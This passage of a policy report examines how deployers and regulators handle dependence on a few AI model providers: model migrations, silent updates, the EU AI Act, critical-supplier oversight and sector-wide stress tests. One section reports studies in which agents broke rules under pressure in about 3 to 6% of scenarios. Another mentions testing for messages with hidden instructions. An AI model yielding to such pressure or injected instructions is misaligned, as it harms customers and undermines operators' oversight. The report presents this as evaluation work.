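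Pandey and Singh also report that their system preserved the conversation in 99.2% of 750 switches, compared with almost none for a standard method. They work for a company that sells such software, and the comparison favours their system because they programmed the "standard" method to discard everything except the customer's last message. The result still shows why a drill should check whether the fallback receives the earlier messages. If it receives only the last one, the customer has to explain the torn coat again, even though every technical monitor shows a successful reply.

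### What changes when an agent moves to another model

An agent moved to a new model can keep its instructions and memory but follow its rules less reliably. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models the same role description, memories and rules, and tested each in workplace scenarios from 12 regulated fields. Most scenarios included pressure to break a rule. Google's Gemma 4 complied 97.1% of the time, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 94.5% and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash 93.8%. At those rates, an organisation that moved its agent from Gemma to GLM would see violations more than double, from 2.9% to 6.2%.

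Asking the agent would not have revealed this, because all three models expressed a strong commitment to the rules before every scenario. The role description and memories also affected the models differently. They raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points but made no clear difference to the other two. Instructions that improve one model's compliance may therefore have little effect on the model that replaces it.

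The evidence that Gemma and DeepSeek differ is weak, because the confidence interval only just excluded zero and Kang and colleagues did not adjust for multiple comparisons. GLM and DeepSeek did not differ significantly, so switching between some models may be harmless.

A replacement can also pick up habits from the model before it. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced models partway through linked tasks such as planning a trip. Replacements generally did better after a stronger model and worse after a weaker one, even when the earlier model had succeeded and failed at the same steps as the replacement would have.

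For one pair of Qwen models, the best way to hand over work depended on which model was taking over. The weaker model completed 28.6% of the remaining tasks when it received the stronger one's full history, but only 14.7% with a summary. The stronger model did better with a summary of the weaker one's work (29.9%) than with the full history (23.7%). If this holds for refunds, the retailer should give a weaker fallback model the full history, then give the main model a summary of the fallback's work when it is available again.

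Long-term memory needs similar care. Goyal and Ray, in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026), recommend testing the new model on the old memory, rebuilding the indexes that the agent searches, and keeping the original records where policy allows. Kang and colleagues report that in this study, memories in a fixed format transferred reliably, while with compressed notes accuracy rose or fell by 9 to 13 points, depending on the direction of the move. The retailer would do better to record each past claim's fault, decision and reason in a form than to keep the agent's own notes.

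The best account of a real migration between models is *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026). In it, staff at Verint describe replacing Claude 3 Haiku, which was about to be retired, in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. They say such migrations come about once a year and affect every product built on the model.

Verint tested 11 candidates that had passed its checks on cost, privacy and licensing. Two could not reliably produce output in the required format, three were not clearly more accurate than the old model, and one was too slow. From the remaining five, Verint chose Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, for most work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for processing files. Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most accurate but was not available in every region Verint serves.

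Rewriting the instructions helped less than expected. Verint rewrote them by hand and with two automatic tools, but no version was clearly better than the original across both sets of test questions. This suggests that a second model may not always need its own instructions, although Verint's task, answering questions from supplied documents, is simpler than deciding refunds.

### When an update makes old tests invalid

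A deployer's safety tests apply only to the system it tested, so they stop being valid when the vendor moves the agent to a new model. A change to the provider's content filters or hidden instructions can also invalidate them, even if the model stays the same.

An organisation can use a fixed version of a model, which the provider promises not to replace with a newer one. This removes the most obvious source of change. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that all nine developers they studied offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a central list showing which version each alias points to. The alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. A customer who used it would have received each new model without changing any code.

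Providers eventually retire fixed versions of their models, and these versions may also keep old security flaws. A provider can still change the filters, routing or numerical precision it uses to run a fixed version. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 hosted models over more than four months. The researchers tracked the probabilities that each model gave to possible next words, which can reveal changes that ordinary answers don't show. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. Two hosting companies declined to give details, so most of these changes remain unconfirmed.

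The retailer therefore needs to repeat its tests after any announced update and at regular intervals in case of unannounced ones. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of change, the probability that two versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

*D* = P(old outcome ≠ new outcome).

If the old agent and the new one decide 12 of 400 saved claims differently, *D* is 3%, or about 18 claims a day. Employees can examine the 12 and decide which version was right. The retailer should first run the old version twice, as Kang and colleagues did, because a model may not give the same answer every time. *D* misses a refund approved for the wrong reason. Saved claims can also become outdated, so *RADE* recommends adding fresh ones.

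An update can score well on average and still have a serious fault. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) recommends grouping tests by type of risk and blocking an update that fails any group. In the paper's exploratory trials, targeted tests caught faults that overall scores missed. For the refund agent, one group might cover customers who mention a disability, and another messages with hidden instructions.

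The retailer can block an update only if the old version stays available while it tests the new one, so the notice period has to cover testing, repairs and approval. If these take ten, ten and five days, the retailer needs 25 days' notice, and the 11 days that GitHub gave for one model would be less than half of that. Buying through a different company sometimes gives more time. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud listed it until 10 September.

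### Who is responsible for what

The EU's AI Act assigns duties according to each company's role and the system's risk. Under the Act, the "provider" of an AI system is the company that develops it and sells it under its own name. For the refund agent, that is the software vendor. The developer of the underlying model has separate duties.

| Company | Main duties under the AI Act | What a contract can add |
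|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model and explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it; assess and reduce systemic risks from the most capable models | Fixed versions; notice of changes and retirements |
| Software vendor | Ensure that people know they are dealing with AI; test, document and monitor high-risk systems | A list of upstream providers; logs; a tested second model; export of the customer's data |
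| Deployer | For high-risk systems, follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months | Deadlines for testing updates and reporting faults |

A refund agent would not normally count as high-risk, so most of the stricter duties would not apply to it. But a deployer can take on the vendor's duties by changing what a system is used for. If the retailer sold in the EU and used its refund agent to decide which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, the agent would become a high-risk system and the retailer would become its provider. The retailer would then be responsible for testing and documenting the system, even though it had never seen the underlying model.

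The Act also requires the vendor of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access the vendor needs. The deployer is not a party to that agreement, so the deployer has to secure what it needs in its own contract with the vendor.

The vendor can't promise more in that contract than it can deliver. If a developer gives the vendor 60 days' notice and the vendor needs 30 to adapt its product, the retailer gets at most 30 days' notice, unless the vendor keeps another model ready. Compensation is a poor substitute, because returning a month's fees would cover little of the cost of 11,400 late refunds. Small buyers may also lack the bargaining power to get better terms. Ni (2026) reports in *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* that executives at US community banks want regulatory standards to address the added risk from AI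 vendors.

### What a deployer cannot verify

A deployer can check what its agent does, but it usually can't confirm which model produced an answer. Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one tested. Only Anthropic named a fixed version that it had tested and that customers could use, and some of its results still came from other internal versions.

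Abraham and Bucknall looked only at public information, and one person did the scoring, although a colleague checked the evidence. Large customers may get more under private contracts. A better link is also possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can later check that the version is identical to the one it tested.

Contracts can also limit the tests a customer may run. Six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Most of these terms are aimed at competitors, so a retailer that tests its own refund agent is unlikely to breach them. It should still ask for written permission, particularly if it wants to publish the results or share them with other retailers.

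## What can regulators do about dependence on a few providers?

An organisation can prepare for the loss of a model, but it has little reason to spend money preventing the harm its failure would cause other people, and it can't see which other organisations would fail at the same time. Regulators can address both problems. Financial regulators have gone furthest, although so far they mostly oversee cloud companies rather than model developers.

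### Why firms prepare too little

A firm that buys a backup pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit, because an outage also costs outsiders money. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose a payment company relies on one model to check for fraud and has a 2% chance each year of losing it for a week. That outage would cost the company £10 million and cost shops that couldn't take payments another £40 million. A backup that prevents both losses costs £300,000 a year.

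If the loss has probability *p*, costs the firm *L* and costs others *E*, the firm gains from a backup costing *C* only if

*p* × *L* > *C*,

but society gains if

*p* × (*L* + *E*) > *C*.

The backup would save the company £200,000 a year on average, which is less than it costs, so the company doesn't buy it. But it would save everyone together £1 million, more than three times its cost.

Markets correct some of this. The shops could demand compensation in their contracts, and a payment company that keeps running while its rivals are down may win their customers. But few shops are large enough to negotiate such terms, and the payment company can't pay out more than it has.

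Firms also can't see the whole web of suppliers. Many American banks can't say what software their IT provider runs, and only 58% of community and midsize banks have the right to audit that provider, according to *New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech* (Pape, 2026). Even a bank with a complete list of its own suppliers wouldn't know how many other banks used them too.

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, warn that a few AI providers can become single points of failure, and that the main developers are outside financial supervisors' reach. They wrote for a committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. They propose, among other things, making AI providers and users bear an appropriate share of the risk. This would turn some of *E* into *L*,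 but somebody would still have to inspect the suppliers.

### How the EU and the UK oversee critical suppliers

A critical third party is a supplier that regulators oversee directly because many regulated firms rely on it. The EU's rules for these suppliers are in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. The UK's rules come from a 2023 law.

| | EU | UK |
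|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets, acting together | The Treasury, usually on the regulators' recommendation |
| Main criteria | Effect of a large failure on financial services; importance of the firms that rely on the supplier; use for critical functions; difficulty of replacing it | Whether disruption could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system |
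| Who oversees | One of the three authorities leads for each supplier | The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA |
| Main powers | Demand information, inspect, recommend changes | Make rules, demand information, investigate, give directions |
| Strongest sanctions | Daily fines for obstructing oversight; as a last resort, national authorities can make firms stop using the supplier | Public censure; restrictions or a ban on serving UK financial firms |

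DORA also requires each financial firm to keep a register of its technology contracts, including the subcontractors behind important services. Regulators can combine the registers to find suppliers that many firms share, which no firm could do alone. But the registers list contracts, so they may not show that a vendor has recently switched to a different model.

In the UK, designated suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, as Tech Monitor explains. They must also plan for an orderly end to important services. If that duty applied to model developers, they could have to give longer notice before retiring a model.

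The strongest sanctions are hard to use. If a regulator banned banks from using a large cloud company, the ban would cause the disruption the regulator was trying to prevent. Regulators will probably rely on inspection and the threat of publicity. Under DORA, they can't fine a supplier just for rejecting a recommendation, but they can make the refusal public.

The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms, and that those firms remain responsible for their own checks and contingency plans. A bank that treated a provider's designation as an endorsement could end up less prepared than before.

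British and EU regulators signed a memorandum in January 2026 on sharing the work of overseeing providers, because the same companies serve both markets (Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026)).

### Is any model developer on the lists?

In November 2025, the EU designated 19 companies as critical technology providers for the finance industry, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg, IBM and the telecoms company Orange, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). The UK's first four designations, of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. More are expected to follow, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

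Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the EU's 19 designated providers or the UK's first four. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop models, but the designated businesses are their cloud and technology arms. Those arms also sell other developers' models, so oversight may improve the systems that deliver a model to a bank, but it can't keep the model available if its developer withdraws it. Amazon's cloud customers would still have lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 even if the cloud had met every resilience standard.

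The main argument for designating a model developer is that many financial firms already use the same few, as the Cambridge survey found. But a firm can usually replace a model faster than a cloud provider, and most of what banks use models for is not yet critical. Compliance costs could also favour the largest developers over smaller rivals. On current evidence, a reasonable middle course is to collect data on which critical functions use which models, and to designate a developer once many firms can't replace it within the acceptable downtime for their services.

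New York has instead amended its RAISE Act to give the state's Department of Financial Services power to make and enforce rules on how large frontier developers manage risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026). This power is not a substitute for oversight of resilience, because a developer could manage catastrophic risks well and still give a bank very little notice before retiring a model.

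### What financial authorities have asked for

Under New York's guidance of 10 September 2026, financial firms should look for single points of failure by checking whether several critical functions depend on the same cloud company, software platform or other shared service (*New York tells financial firms to update cyber risk assessments* (2026)). The state's earlier guidance on vendors did not include this check. Firms must update their risk assessments at least once a year and after any change that materially alters their risk. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Risk Assessments* (2026) notes that such changes may include significant developments in frontier AI models. The guidance creates no new rules, but WilmerHale expects examiners to use it as their standard.

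This should help a bank discover that its fraud checks and customer service would fail together, but not that 50 competitors would fail at the same moment. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, faces a similar limitation with its 2026 consultation on sound practices for firms that adopt AI. Better practice at each firm reduces failures, but only an authority that collects information from all the firms can find the dependencies they share.

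In *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*, a paper for the European Central Bank (ECB), Weistroffer (2026) warns that institutions can share a risk even if they use AI for different tasks. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper calls on authorities to gather better information about how firms use AI, watch critical providers more closely, and adapt market safeguards and their own skills to the new risks. Banks are also exposed through the companies they lend to, since AI may disrupt those companies.

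The ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, said in September that the growth of AI is testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across many institutions. Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks already use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026).

The ESRB's main concern in 2026 has been cyberattacks. It issued a formal warning about frontier models on 25 June, and its July report, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), explains that these models can quickly find many serious software flaws. Firms and their critical suppliers therefore have less time to fix flaws before attackers exploit them, and one flaw in a critical supplier's software can expose every customer.

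The debate in the UK has been about how quickly to act. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It asked for AI-specific stress tests and for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. The committee said it could not understand why the Treasury had been so slow to use its powers.

The Bank of England rejected the accusation. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor, listed the Bank's surveys, meetings with firms and work on AI scenarios in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She wrote that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole financial system, but that the risk could grow rapidly. She also confirmed that the Treasury could designate an AI provider whose failure would threaten financial stability.

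The Bank's October survey with the FCA found that very few firms had broadly autonomous agents, which supports Breeden's view on autonomy. It also found that outside suppliers provided more than half of the firms' most important AI systems, which supports the committee's view on dependence. The committee was also right about the delay, because the Treasury named no critical third parties for 18 months after the rules for them took effect in January 2025. The Treasury has so far met only the part of the committee's request that concerned cloud providers.

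### Testing the loss of a model across a sector

Regulators can use a sector-wide stress test to check whether firms' fallback plans would work if all the firms used them at once. Suppose 60 banks use model A, and if it becomes unavailable, 45 plan to switch to model B and 15 to model C. B and C each have enough spare computing capacity for 20 banks. Twenty-five banks would have no service, while C could still take five more. Each bank could still pass a test of its own plan, because B and C have enough capacity for any one bank switching alone.

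A regulator could find this problem without a live test by asking every firm for its fallback and expected demand, then asking the providers how much they could supply. A live test would also reveal problems such as expired keys and request limits, but it could cause a real outage. Detailed results would help attackers find weak points, so regulators should publish only totals. The main drawback is that the work would take up specialists' time at every firm.

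The Bank's existing work only partly covers this. Breeden describes analysis of how AI could affect the economy and asset prices, simulations of AI traders that act alike, and plans to include AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests. Those scenarios could include the loss of a model. The committee asked for tests of "AI-driven market shocks", which concern investment losses more than interrupted services.

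A good test would also include a model that keeps running but gives wrong answers, since that failure might never trigger firms' fallbacks. A regulator could give the same misleading documents to test copies of many firms' agents and count how many made the same mistake.

### Reporting faults that look small

Incident reporting helps regulators find a shared fault that no single firm would recognise. Suppose 100 banks each average about two unexplained AI errors a week, and a model update raises that to three. One bank would probably attribute the extra error to chance. A regulator that received every report would see the total rise from about 200 to 300. If the errors are normally independent, the total usually varies by only about 14 (the square root of 200), so the increase would be obvious.

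Most reporting rules would miss a fault that causes one extra error a week. DORA, for example, requires firms to report major incidents, and this would not count as one. Regulators could add a short form for minor faults that records the model, its version and the type of mistake. This would produce thousands of extra reports, many of them trivial, and firms might hide faults if they feared punishment. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others, which reduces that fear because NASA doesn't regulate airlines.

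Suppliers should report as well. Developers' public status pages rarely give the cause of a disruption, so even a customer that notices a pattern often can't tell whether the model, the cloud service or the network failed.

### Making it easier to switch

Competition and portability rules help customers who can't leave a supplier when it raises prices, imposes worse terms or announces that it will retire a model. From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans cloud companies from charging customers to switch. This removes one of the main costs of leaving, though customers still have to rebuild software that relies on features specific to their old cloud.

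A similar rule for AI agents could require vendors to let customers export their instructions, logs, test cases and memory in a common format. That would make switching vendors faster, but customers would still have to test the new model.

These rules help little during an outage, because few customers can switch providers within hours. They also can't remove all the causes of concentration. The Bank of England's AI Consortium, a group of public and private experts, concluded that concentration "arises from underlying characteristics of AI provision", particularly in models and computing (Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience*). A new developer needs enormous amounts of computing power before it has any customers, regardless of the rules on exit fees.

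Requiring portability has moderate drawbacks. Cloud companies may recover lost fees by raising other prices, and a common format could become outdated as agents change. Each export also creates another copy of sensitive data. Even so, portability is worth requiring early because building it into a new product costs much less than adding it after thousands of customers depend on the product.

In October 2025, the New York Department of Financial Services advised that where an industry is so concentrated that a firm can't choose its vendor freely, the firm should document the risk and add its own safeguards (Mondaq's *New York Department of Financial Services Industry Letter Foreshadowing Enforcement*). This is sensible for an individual firm, but it doesn't reduce the concentration.

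### Public computing and public models

A government can pay for computing or models that no company can withdraw. Swiss public universities released Apertus, an open-weight model, in September 2025 after training it on a public supercomputer. The same year, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. These projects mainly support research and industry, but governments could reserve some capacity for essential services that lose access to their usual model.

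An emergency reserve of chips is expensive to leave idle. At £2 an hour for each chip, 10,000 chips would cost about £175 million a year. If essential services needed them for 19 days every ten years, the chips would be idle more than 99% of the time. Researchers could use them the rest of the time if they agreed to give them up in an emergency.

The reserve would also have to run a model that the services had already tested, because a public model may be weaker than the commercial one it replaces and hospitals would need practice in using it. The reserve would still depend on some foreign suppliers. Apertus, like most other models, was trained on Nvidia chips. But chips a government already owns keep running after a supplier stops selling new ones, so the reserve would protect better against a sudden withdrawal than against a long trade dispute.

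### More suppliers, similar mistakes

Adding suppliers protects a sector against an outage at one of them, but does much less against errors that their models share. Suppose each agent's errors have variance σ², agents on the same developer's model make identical errors, and the correlation between different developers' models is ρ. If *h* is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index divided by 10,000, the variance of the whole sector's average error is

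σ² × (*h* + ρ × (1 − *h*)).

The first part comes from agents that share a developer and the second from agents that don't. By Menlo Ventures' figures, the index for model developers is about 2,800. If ten developers had equal shares, it would be 1,000.

| Correlation between developers' models | Variance at an index of 2,800 | Variance at an index of 1,000 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28σ² | 0.10σ² | 64% |
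| 0.5 | 0.64σ² | 0.55σ² | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.93σ² | 0.91σ² | 2% |

The simulated-market study by Ross and colleagues suggests a correlation of about 0.5. The study tested only a few models on one kind of decision, so the correlation may be very different for fraud checks or loans. But if it is close to 0.5, even very successful competition policy would remove only a small part of the risk.

Regulators might reduce shared errors more by encouraging different kinds of system. A bank could check a language model's decisions with fixed rules or an older statistical model, which would be less likely to make the same mistakes. In simulations by Anand and colleagues, investors that were Q-learning programs behaved very differently from those that were language models. The simpler check would be less capable, but it would only need to catch the worst errors.

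### Does a country need to own its AI?

Technological sovereignty is a country's ability to keep using and controlling important technology without another country's permission. Some people think this requires domestic ownership. Their best evidence is the American order that disabled Fable 5 for customers worldwide. Domestic companies would also keep more of the profits and skills at home.

The British trade association techUK considers control and choice more important than ownership. Its paper of 25 November 2026 examines how more competition and choice among AI and cloud suppliers could help financial services grow, according to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026). On this view, a bank is better off if it can switch between several good suppliers than if it is locked into one domestic supplier. techUK has an interest in the outcome because its members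 include large American technology companies that would lose business if Britain favoured domestic ones.

Ownership and control can come apart, as four ways for a British hospital to run a model show.

| Arrangement | The US orders the developer to cut off foreign customers | The US orders American cloud companies to do so |
|---|---|---|
| American closed model on an American company's cloud | Stops | Stops |
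| British model on an American company's cloud | Continues | Stops |
| American open-weight model on British-owned computers | The downloaded copy still works | Continues |
| British model on British-owned computers | Continues | Continues |

Using a British developer's model doesn't protect a hospital if the model runs on an American cloud. If the hospital already has its own copy of the weights, relying on a foreign developer does little harm, although an export order could still make an organisation with American business afraid to keep using its copy.

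techUK's position is more convincing for ordinary work. Requiring every retailer to buy a domestic model would raise costs and probably leave customers with worse refund agents, all to prevent an interruption that most retailers could survive. For essential services, choice is not enough if every option is subject to the same foreign government. Those services need at least one tested fallback outside its reach. That requirement is much narrower, and cheaper, than a national champion in every layer of the supply chain.

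### Hospitals, energy and government

Other sectors can copy the parts of financial regulation that gather information. Hospitals, electricity companies and government departments could keep registers of the AI models their important services use, report faults in a common format and take part in joint tests. The EU's NIS2 directive already requires many energy, health and public bodies, and cloud companies, to manage cyber risks and give an early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed letting regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services outside finance.

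Financial rules about harm are harder to apply to other sectors, because a bank can compensate customers after an outage but a hospital often can't undo the harm to a patient. A hospital's regulator should therefore require a manual process that staff practise regularly, even if the benefit on an average day wouldn't justify the cost. An electricity network needs controls that keep it physically safe without any AI model.

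Finance also has unusually powerful regulators. They license firms, employ specialists and can demand data that a hospital inspector has neither the authority to obtain nor the staff to analyse. Government departments are large customers, so they can write notice periods, audit rights and data export into their contracts without waiting for a new law. Small towns and hospitals could get similar terms by buying together, though a joint purchase from one vendor would create another shared dependency.

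Financial regulators also have a reason to want better protection in other sectors. Cecchetti and colleagues note that the failure of an AI system running an energy grid or telecoms network could stop digital payments and quickly become a financial crisis. The current UK regime would examine Amazon's services to a bank but not its services to the electricity company that powers the bank. A single regulator for suppliers shared by several sectors could cover both, and would spare suppliers from answering the same questions from each sector's regulator. It would need staff who understand hospitals and power stations as well as banks, and governments would have to decide which service a supplier restores first when it can't restore them all.
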